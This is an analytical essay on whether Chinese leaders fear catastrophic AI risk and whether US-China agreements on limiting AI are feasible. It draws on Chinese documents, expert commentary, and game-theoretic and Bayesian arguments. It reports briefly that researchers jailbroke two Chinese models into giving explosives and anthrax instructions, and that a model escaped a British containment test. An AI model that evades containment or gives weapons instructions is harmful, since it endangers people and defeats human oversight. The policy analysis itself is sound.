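# Does China's leadership fear catastrophic AI risk? How hawks and cooperation advocates read the evidence

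## What is disputed, who disputes it, and how leaders' views can be known

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because AI systems act on their own. In September 2026 several leaders of American AI companies called for slower development of the most capable models, and a common reply was to point to China. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) sets out the reasoning in *How China Thinks About AI*. As he often hears it, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot, because it can slow down only if China does and China will not.

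The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disagrees with it has to reject one of them. The disputed premise here is that China will not slow down, and people tend to be more confident of it than their knowledge justifies. Thompson describes AI insiders who tell him they aren't experts on China and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do.

That premise is a forecast of how a government will behave, but most arguments about it depend on how "concerned" Chinese leaders are. The word can refer to at least three things. The first is belief, or whether the leaders think an AI catastrophe is possible. The second is priority, or how high they rank the danger against economic growth and rivalry with the United States. The third is restraint, or whether the danger would lead them to accept binding limits on China's own AI.

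Belief in catastrophic AI risk and willingness to accept limits can easily exist without each other, and not only in China. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Yet his company builds some of the most capable models in the world. A government could likewise believe in the danger and race anyway. It could also accept limits while caring little about the danger, if the limits held a rival back more. Proof that Xi Jinping, the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, believes in catastrophic risk would therefore weaken the premise but not refute it, because the premise is about restraint.

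### The two camps and the ground between them

Everyone in this dispute thinks AI risk is serious. That excludes people like Sriram Krishnan, a Trump White House adviser who called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction.

In this dispute, hawks are people who take the risk seriously but want the United States to keep its lead because they doubt that Beijing's stated concern can support an agreement. Two widely read essays from 2024 made versions of the case for a lead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly, restrict rivals' access to advanced chips, and offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they liberalised. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued that the survival of the free world was at stake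 and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Amodei also made the September 2026 proposal to "pace the frontier", so the same person can distrust Beijing and want to slow down.

Cooperation advocates think Beijing's concern is real enough, or can become real enough, to build agreements on. Transformer's article leans towards this view. Its author wrote the underlying research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article draws on several specialists who think Americans misread China: Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank; Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing; and Samm Sacks of New America. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret every development in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work,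 and that China's political leaders do not. This partly weakens the advocates' own case, because leaders who do not expect AGI have less reason to fear it as well as less reason to race towards it.

Several writers fall in between. Smith thinks China still has to be made "properly scared", which implies that its leaders are not yet scared enough but could be. Catherine Thorbecke, in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, but she still wants China to work with other countries on the threats that both sides recognise. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risk but argues that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety is in key respects unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

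### Which Chinese sources carry weight

Chinese leaders argue in private and publish what they have settled. Howard Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes a classified channel, an internal channel where officials may dispute proposals, and an open channel for the result. Because the open texts present settled positions, they are authoritative but poor evidence of doubt or dissent. If members of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, disagree about AI risk, outsiders will probably not read about it.

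Analysts therefore rank texts by who stands behind them. Xi's own speeches rank first as evidence of what he thinks. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, according to *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Documents that the Party's leaders approve collectively rank close behind the speeches, and ahead of them as evidence of what the Party as an institution has decided. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese texts, regards the report to the Party Congress as arguably the most authoritative of all. Decisions of the Central Committee's plenums, its full meetings, rank with it. The Party says that drafting the 2013 plenum decision took 200 days and repeated rounds of revision, so a sentence on AI safety in the July 2024 Third Plenum decision is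 unlikely to reflect only one official's interest.

Readouts, the official summaries of closed meetings, come next and are usually the only public record of those meetings. Essays in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, rank below them. Ministers and provincial leaders write many of these essays, and CSIS treats the journal as an early guide to policy, but the rank of a single essay is open to argument. When *Qiushi* carried a warning in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival, Sheehan called it the strongest such language in so authoritative an outlet, while jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautioned that some may read it as the journal's own view. Wang generally considers a signed article without marks of institutional backing only semi-authoritative, since it shows what one influential person thinks and perhaps what others are disputing internally.

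Ministry rules and technical standards rank lower still but are far more specific. An influential standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework is useful mainly as a record of how technical experts and policy advisers see the risks, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) presents it that way.

Expert commentary comes last. It still matters because scholars help to frame policy before officials write it, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* by Logogram points out, but it is easy to collect selectively. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered striking Chinese warnings about intelligence explosions and self-replicating systems. They searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, found mostly experts, and said they could not see policymakers' private discussions.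 Their collection establishes that the worry exists in China, but not how common it is or whether the Politburo shares it.

Audience matters as well as rank. A government has more reason to choose its words for effect when addressing foreigners, as Xi did in his Shanghai speech, than when instructing the officials who must carry out a plenum decision. Word counts can mislead. Wang criticises analysts who inferred a change of priorities because "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. He would look instead at where a set phrase first appeared, where it sits in the major documents, and whether other leaders took it up.

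### What a study session is

Much of the evidence on Xi's view of AI comes from a Politburo study session, a closed lecture for the Party's top leaders followed by remarks from the General Secretary. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, began holding these sessions in December 2002, and they continue under Xi. CSIS recorded that he chaired the current Politburo's 27th session, on modernising the armed forces, on 30 July 2026.

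A Politburo collective study session lasts two hours, with about 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the General Secretary to close, according to Lance Gore (2020) in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*. Politburo members, the Party's General Office and various policy bodies can propose topics. Xi probably has the final say on them, according to Brian Hart (2021) in *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities*. The Party's Central Policy Research Office then appears to vet both the lecturer and the lecture. Preparation takes months. One scholar who lectured in 2004 described four months of work and several mock seminars for a 45-minute talk, and an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says there are up to three dress rehearsals.

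Xi's remarks at Politburo study sessions are probably prepared in advance, so they don't show that a professor's lecture on AI risk alarmed him. Xinhua names the topic and the lecturer and reports selected parts of the leader's remarks, but leaves out the discussion. Under Hu, it did so within 24 hours, and the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* sensibly infers that someone had written the remarks beforehand. The Party may publish a full text much later, as it did in August 2020 with Xi's remarks from a November 2015 session, or never. Gore thinks the sessions under Xi have become more a way to signal policy than to learn.

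A readout is therefore better evidence of Xi's priorities than of his beliefs. It shows what he wanted officials to hear. Hart notes that ministries study the remarks and that 2021 guidance on blockchain cited what Xi had said at a session two years earlier.

The Politburo has held two sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025, and experts have read the second differently. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the 2025 readout, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found in it Xi's most direct acknowledgement yet of AI safety concerns. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since earlier statements, and by the absence of any mention of large language models or AGI. Both readings fit the text, since Singer was comparing Xi's words with his earlier statements and Toner was also comparing them with developments in AI.

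### One word for safety and security

Translation adds another difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "AI safety" for preventing harm from AI systems and "AI security" for protecting those systems from attack. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, as well as in the terms for "national security" and "political security".

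A translator's choice between "safe" and "secure" can change what a foreign reader understands, and counts of Chinese references to AI safety in translation partly depend on such choices. In the DigiChina collection, two analysts from Concordia AI quoted a phrase of Xi's as "safe, reliable, and controllable". DigiChina had translated the same words in 2018 with "secure" in place of "safe". Xinhua's English report of the Shanghai speech has "secure and controllable".

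The ambiguity of *anquan* matters because the word covers very different dangers. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, which set out six categories of AI risk. Chen began with political security, warning that hostile forces could spread synthetic video and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. The latest governance framework from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of public-facing AI services, includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Lee also finds Xi's phrase "human control" ambiguous, because it leaves open whose control he means.

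A hawk can thus read a call for AI *anquan* as a call for censorship, while a cooperation advocate can read it as a call for safe machines. Both are correct translations, so only statements that specify the danger are worth arguing over.

### How far a statement should move a reader

Even a statement that names the danger may be cheap talk, a statement with so little downside that sincere and insincere speakers alike would make it. A costly signal is an act with downsides that a sincere actor would accept and an insincere one usually would not. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI and argues that a government can make its intentions credible through commitments that would hurt it politically, reputationally or financially if it backed out.

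The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis against its rival by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is sincere about catastrophic risk, which gives odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Beijing then issues a statement of concern. A sincere government would do so with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.75, or a probability of about 43%. The statement is evidence of sincerity, but it raises the observer's estimate by only about three percentage points.

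Silence would have changed the observer's estimate more than the statement did, because nearly every government says the expected thing. On the same figures, a sincere government stays silent with probability 0.1 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. Silence is therefore half as likely from a sincere government, and it would lower the observer's estimate that the government is sincere from 40% to 25%.

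Additional statements add less evidence than they seem to, because Chinese officials repeat the leader's phrases to show loyalty, a practice Wang calls *biaotai* (表态). Ten independent statements of this kind would raise an estimate of 40% to about 68%, but ten officials using Xi's words are closer to one observation than to ten. The repetition does show that the bureaucracy has adopted the line, which is relevant to how much priority the issue gets.

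If a sincere government would perform an act with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, the ratio is 5, and the same observer goes from 40% to about 77%. This arithmetic supports the ChinaTalk contributor's remark that actions, not words, will decide whether Beijing is serious about reducing risk. All these probabilities are invented for illustration, and with real acts the harder probability to estimate is the insincere government's. A rule that made Chinese companies test their models before release would cost them money, but a government that cared only about controlling information might write much the same rule, which would bring the ratio back towards 1.

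## The case that Beijing's concern is real and can support agreements

Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an interview with two members of Concordia AI, opens with a brief version of the advocates' case, which is that China's government and AI researchers know the risks and are working on them, so international coordination is "quite possible". The step from that awareness and work to international coordination is a large one.

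The fuller argument has four steps. First, the Communist Party has reasons to fear AI that it cannot control. Second, Chinese official documents describe that danger more specifically than they used to, which suggests that somebody is studying it. Third, the state already regulates AI companies closely and could make them obey limits. Finally, rivals that distrust each other have made narrow agreements about shared dangers. Few people defend every step, and those who defend some of them want Beijing to do quite different things.

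### The Party's own interest in control

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, makes a case for cooperation that does not depend on Beijing's goodwill. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because both sides lose if either one finishes. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that governments that understand this should first ban uncontrollable AI at home, much as they ban unsafe drugs, and then coordinate with each other. In Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), he said China would have an incentive to ban such AI even if the United States did not exist, because its government wants to stay in control.

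Sheehan and Singer (2025), two China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, reach a similar conclusion from Chinese documents. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, they count among the Party's fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control. According to the journalist Victor Tangermann, Elon Musk said he made this argument to senior Chinese leaders, warning them that a "digital superintelligence" could take over their country. Musk thought the warning resonated, but that is only his impression.

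An incentive like this appeals to people who distrust official statements, since it would exist even if Beijing had never mentioned AI safety. But almost any government would want to avoid being overthrown by an AI system. That would lead China's leaders to restrain their own AI development only if they also think that such a system could arrive fairly soon, and that one built in China might escape as easily as one built in the United States.

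Most of the evidence on timing goes against Tegmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. Opinion may have moved since then. By November 2026 the heads of Chinese AI companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself, according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is that these companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be the kind most likely to unseat a government.

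Chinese leaders may also be confident that they can control whatever China builds. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up the people responsible. A government that believes this would work can fear rogue AI and still build more powerful systems. Beijing did something similar with the internet, which also threatened the Party's control, by censoring it rather than giving it up. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs expect to piggyback on American work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Safety incidents could weaken this confidence. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British test environment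 meant to contain it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Whether Beijing would want to halt depends on how likely its leaders think they are to lose control. Suppose, using invented figures, that they think losing control of a superintelligence would be nine times as bad as having the only obedient one would be good. If the United States had already stopped, China would do better to stop too only if the chance of losing control were above 10%, where the expected loss (0.1 × 9) equals the expected gain (0.9 × 1). Leaders who put the chance at 3% would want to keep building and would be tempted to cheat on any agreement, while leaders who put it at 30% would want to stop as long as the Americans did. Even the second group would gain much less from stopping alone, because an American system that escaped would threaten the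 Party too. An incentive to stop that would hold if the United States did not exist may therefore fail when the United States is racing. Tegmark's argument supports a joint halt better than it supports the idea that China will hold back by itself.

### From political content to loss of control

Matt Sheehan told China Media Project, in an interview about the Third Plenum, that the Party's talk of AI "safety" had for years been mostly about ideology and political stability. He thought officials had recently begun to use the term more as Westerners do, with catastrophic risks in mind. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) wrote that these concerns had become a higher priority for Beijing but were still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

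Successive editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework fit the view that Beijing's concern is real. The 2024 edition said that future AI might copy itself and seek power, the 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and the 2026 edition describes self-improvement as a trend that has already begun. Sheehan and Singer think the 2025 text was written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. It came out during a domestic cybersecurity week, and China presented a much vaguer initiative at the UN General Assembly the following week. The first edition had also led to domestic technical standards. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would probably have saved the detailed document for the UN, though the 2024 and 2025 editions both came with official English translations.

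The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence, collects such signals in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, which had eleven entries when it appeared in April 2026. Six cite Chinese officials or documents that the government issued or signed, and none of the six mentions extinction. The closest is a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador said that humanity must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. The starker warnings come from scholars. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao called for attention to "existential risks".

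By October MIRI had strengthened its official entries somewhat. It added Xi's own call in July 2026 for measures to prevent loss of control, along with the framework's new passage on self-improvement. It also dropped an article from *The Economist* that had described Xi as taking the "doomers" seriously.

The survey is good evidence that Chinese officials want to discuss the problem but, as its title suggests, it collects only encouraging signals. The October version leaves out the foreign ministry's reaction to the American proposals for a slowdown a month earlier. Lee reports that the ministry dismissed them as "fearmongering". No entry records a Chinese official offering to stop or slow the development of more capable AI. The survey is therefore consistent with the view that Beijing favours talks and opposes limits.

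### Whether China could enforce limits

China's existing rules make it easier to imagine Beijing keeping an agreement. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) explains that developers must register their models with the government and assess their safety. If regulators began to worry that AI could help people make biological weapons, they could add a test for that to the assessment. *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, by Ng's Concordia AI colleague Tse, points to the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that China built the world's most extensive AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation.

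All this is evidence that Beijing can control its AI companies, but not that it is willing to. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy describes how the Party reasserted control over technology companies from 2020 to 2022, then loosened its restrictions to revive growth. This suggests that Beijing can discipline its companies but may stop when the economic cost rises. The current rules also mostly cover services that companies offer to the public. A dangerous model could escape during training or internal use, before its developer had anything to register, so inspectors would need access to the labs to enforce a halt.

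### Agreements without trust

Advocates think the two governments can cooperate without trusting each other. At a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington in April 2026, Tegmark pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had no deep trust when they discussed nuclear disarmament, but each knew that the other did not want to commit suicide (transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*). A more recent example is the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, cites it in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026).

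The comparison with Reagan and Gorbachev is weak in that both men knew what nuclear weapons did, while nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the two governments may not agree that they share a danger. Tegmark more or less grants this. He told the panel that the incentives would align once national security officials in both countries better understood the risk, which is a prediction about what leaders will come to believe.

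Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing starts from dangers that both governments already recognise. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) thinks the most promising subject is misuse by terrorists, criminals and other groups outside government, particularly for cyberattacks and biological weapons. She also proposes emergency contacts between the relevant agencies, because one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A government could want such a contact without expecting superintelligence. However, Singer (2026) notes that some of the most useful protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, would have to apply worldwide, not just in China and the United States.

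### A halt, parallel work or persuasion

The most ambitious advocates want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Zeng Yi told Sanders's panel that development should stop because nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that the United States had never seriously asked China to join in stopping it. For this plan to work, Chinese leaders would have to believe that superintelligence is feasible and dangerous whoever builds it. They would also have to care more about that danger than about the advantages of building it first, and let outsiders check that Chinese labs had stopped.

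The diplomatic record so far offers little evidence that Beijing's concern can support agreements. Lee reports that the September 2026 summit in Washington produced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but no agreement to slow down. After meeting Xi again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and China's short account of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Krueger's complaint makes the lack of an agreement to slow down less damaging to the advocates' case. Trump had written before the September talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", so Beijing did not have to turn down an American offer. The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark is harder to reconcile with the advocates' case.

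Sheehan asks for much less. Under his "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two exchange some information about threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary. American officials could not take Chinese assurances at face value, but he thinks a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Such a conversation is a better test than assurances because expertise is harder to fake than concern. This approach requires Beijing to want its own systems to be safe and to send people who understand them, and it could work even if Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was decades away. Brian Tse's suggestions in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, are somewhat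 more ambitious because they include red lines that both countries would share.

Xiao and Sheehan both favour modest cooperation, but their views on American sanctions and export controls are in tension. Xiao says talks would go better if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before them. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for looser chip controls. If Beijing asked for restraint, it could be hard to tell whether it wanted better conditions for talks or a concession.

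A third group thinks Beijing's concern is still too weak but could grow. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) concedes that until recently Chinese policymakers took large-scale AI risks less seriously than political and social ones, and compares this with their earlier attitude to climate change. China long resisted binding limits on emissions, and some Chinese commentators called climate change a Western conspiracy to hold the country back. Then a four-year study by twelve government agencies, published in 2006, found that warming already threatened China's ecosystems and food supply. By 2011 clean technology was central to the country's five-year plan. On this view, a Chinese study of what AI could do to China might have a similar effect, and would persuade officials more than foreign demands do. The Carnegie Endowment sees China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025, as proof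 that safety ideas can spread between political systems without a treaty.

The climate comparison also shows how slow persuasion can be. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but in 2007, after the study came out, President Hu Jintao still said that economic development came first for developing countries. Climate policy also had economic benefits that a limit on AI may lack. Clean energy reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gas and gave it industries that it now dominates. Chan replies that energy security cannot explain why China is moving away from coal, which it has in abundance. That is a fair argument that the concern became genuine, but it doesn't show that it would have prevailed without the economic benefits.

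### What the advocates concede

Several of these writers acknowledge weaknesses in their case. Sheehan and Singer concede that the 2025 framework is not binding, that China's binding AI rules have mainly aimed to control political content, and that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. When Ng spoke in 2024, China's official guidance mentioned deception and self-replication but had no concrete tests for them. Xiao admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue it agreed to. These concessions do little to weaken the argument that the state can enforce rules, but they make it doubtful that Beijing would use that ability against catastrophic risk if doing so slowed growth.

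Sheehan concedes the most to the hawks. He thinks meaningful binding agreements are probably impossible for now, and that parallel safety work in the two countries may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. His proposal requires the least of Beijing and is therefore the easiest to defend on present evidence, but it would leave both countries free to keep racing.

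## The case that Beijing's concern is tactical or outranked

Hawks can accept most of what the advocates say about Chinese documents and still reject an agreement. They disagree among themselves about where the advocates' case fails. Some think Chinese leaders don't believe in catastrophic AI risk and talk about it because doing so is useful (the tactical version). Others think the leaders believe in the risk but care more about power and growth (the priorities version). Still others think the leaders might prefer that everyone stopped, but would cheat on a deal because they expect Washington to cheat (the mistrust version).

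Hawks often treat these three explanations as one, but they have different consequences. If the concern is only a tactic, talks about it will achieve little. If power and growth outrank it, a frightening accident might change the ranking. If mistrust is the obstacle, inspections might help. Hawks need only one of the three to be true to conclude that a deal based on Beijing's word would fail. Someone who gives each a 25% chance is 75% confident in that conclusion, even though each explanation on its own is probably false.

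### What hawks fear from a Chinese lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known early version of the argument. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought the leading country could use part of its lead to deal with alignment problems if it were a year or two ahead, but would have almost no time for them if it were only a month or two ahead. He also thought American labs were wasting their lead because their security was too poor to keep their secrets from China.

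Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, developed the point about security in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They also worry about loss of control, but they warn that China could steal American models and sabotage the data centres that run them. If China can steal the best American model, it has less need to train its own, so a Chinese promise to stop training powerful models is worth less than it seems.

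In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power. He reasoned that China is second only to the United States in AI and has an autocratic government that already uses AI for surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. He added that autocracies now need people to carry out their orders, and that AI systems might not refuse as people sometimes do. He also feared that swarms of autonomous drones might be used against other countries, and he was not confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country with much better AI, because it might learn to find submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches.

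If China won the race after taking every precaution against loss of control, Amodei would still expect one of the outcomes he most wants to prevent. Evidence that Xi fears rogue AI therefore addresses only part of the hawks' case.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but fairly objects that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination. Drones also need factories, minerals and trained crews, and a lead in one kind of AI may not carry over to another. Bauschard is less fair when he charges that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control and then assumes it will obey Beijing. In the passage he quotes, Amodei covers both cases: Chinese projects would run the alignment risks, and if they avoided them they could dominate democracies. Bauschard's most serious objection is that a large American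 lead might encourage Beijing to act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI before the lead became permanent.

### Safety as a tactic

The best documentary support for the view that Beijing's concern is tactical comes from an expert commentary that accompanied the Cyberspace Administration's safety framework. According to China Media Project, the commentary said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand globally. This establishes a commercial motive, but not that it is the only one, since a government that promotes its AI as safe may also want it to be safe.

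The same article proposes judging Beijing's rhetoric by "observable safety failures" and reports some. In late 2025 its researchers got past the safeguards of two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Both models gave instructions for making explosives and anthrax. OpenAI had since fixed the vulnerability, and it closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. DeepSeek's own technical papers reported that users could break its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models.

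This is a better test than counting statements, which take little effort to make, but it most directly measures the competence of companies and regulators. The same failures might occur under a government that had only recently begun to worry about biological weapons. They cast more doubt on Beijing's concern when compared with the political censorship that the researchers have repeatedly found in Chinese models. Chinese companies evidently can restrict what their models say when the Party insists, so the failures suggest that by late 2025 it had not insisted nearly as hard on restricting answers about anthrax. That supports the view that other priorities outrank Beijing's concern at least as well as it supports the view that the concern is tactical.

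Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, says in its *China's Mythos Moment* that Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai could be an exercise in managing foreigners, like Xi's speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017. He defended free trade there, days before Donald Trump first took office, but Schneider says China turned to economic coercion soon afterwards, once it had security disputes with its neighbours. China punished South Korean businesses in 2017 over an American missile-defence system, for example, and put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine in 2020.

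Hawks can easily read too much into this comparison. Schneider makes it while arguing that China will not keep giving away its most powerful models, so he mainly doubts Xi's promise of openness. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is different, because coercing South Korea served China's security as Beijing saw it, whereas losing control of an AI system would damage that security. The Davos precedent is a good reason to expect Xi to drop a promise when it conflicts with China's interests, but hawks still have to show that human control conflicts with those interests. A trailing country might also call for restraint to gain time to catch up, but that suspicion doesn't depend on the Davos precedent.

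### Concern that loses to power and growth

The argument that Beijing puts other priorities above safety has the most evidence behind it. Even Sheehan and Singer, on the other side of the debate, concede that Beijing gives development more weight than risk. China Media Project, which predicts "China first, not safety first", adds that the government's 2017 AI plan named higher international standing as AI's main benefit. A later target called for AI to reach 70% of China's society and economy within about two years. Provincial governments have often ignored safety rules when the central government wanted growth, as they did with pollution in the 1990s and 2000s.

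Beijing's response to the American proposals of September 2026 fits this reading. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap.

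However, most of this evidence concerns ordinary trade-offs, such as whether to delay a product or slow its adoption, and governments everywhere decide many of those in favour of growth. A target for AI adoption is little help in predicting how Chinese leaders would choose if they thought one more training run had a 10% chance of killing everyone. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Beijing does not yet seem to consider the danger large enough to justify giving up much.

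Schneider expects Beijing to hold back a dangerous model because the security services would not want to share a weapon with their enemies. He and his colleagues considered what Beijing would do when a Chinese lab matched Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. He gave a 65% chance to a staged release that began with ministries and trusted companies, 20% to an ordinary release and 15% to the state keeping the model for itself. His colleague Irene Zhang put the chance of a secret model at 45%, although she also listed signs that the leadership's concern was real. If she is right, fear of a powerful model could make China more secretive, and a secret model is much harder to include in an agreement.

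### The fear of being cheated

Aschenbrenner thought mistrust made it fanciful to hope that both governments would sign a treaty once they took superintelligence seriously. But they would then also see that a government that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Each would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would know that the other was tempted too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing values a joint halt at 10, racing while the Americans stop at 6, racing while they race at 2, and stopping while they secretly continue at −10. If *p* is the probability that the Americans keep their word, the expected value to Beijing is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) for stopping and 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for racing. Stopping is better only if *p* is above 0.75. A government that sincerely preferred a joint halt to winning would therefore still race if it were 70% sure that the Americans would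 keep their word.

In the priorities version, the value to Beijing of racing while the Americans stop rises from 6 to 12. No value of *p* then makes stopping the better choice, because Beijing would cheat even if it were certain that the Americans would comply. Better information about American labs could persuade a government with the original value of 6 to stop, but one with a value of 12 would also have to fear being caught and punished.

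Chinese leaders have some reason to put *p* low. On 13 September 2026 Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States was ahead and that whoever won AI would win, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网. American leaders have also abandoned agreements before. Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to it. The mistrust version is the least insulting to Beijing because it attributes to Chinese leaders only the suspicion that American hawks feel themselves.

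### Two assurances from 2015

Hawks often argue that Beijing's word is unreliable, citing two assurances Xi gave on his September 2015 visit to Washington, as well as earlier Soviet cheating on arms treaties.

At a summit, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They did not rule out spying for national security. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Another company, CrowdStrike, saw hackers it linked to the Chinese government trying to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the summit. By late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.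 That December, American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations.

It is hard to establish how far China complied, because the understanding depended on why hackers stole something, and plans for a jet engine are useful to both an air force and a manufacturer. The decline in intrusions also has several possible explanations, including a reorganisation of the Chinese military, more skilful hackers and the sanctions that Washington was threatening before the summit. If the threat of sanctions was the main cause, the episode suggests that Beijing can restrain itself when it expects to be punished otherwise. An agreement could make use of that restraint, even though it is different from keeping a promise.

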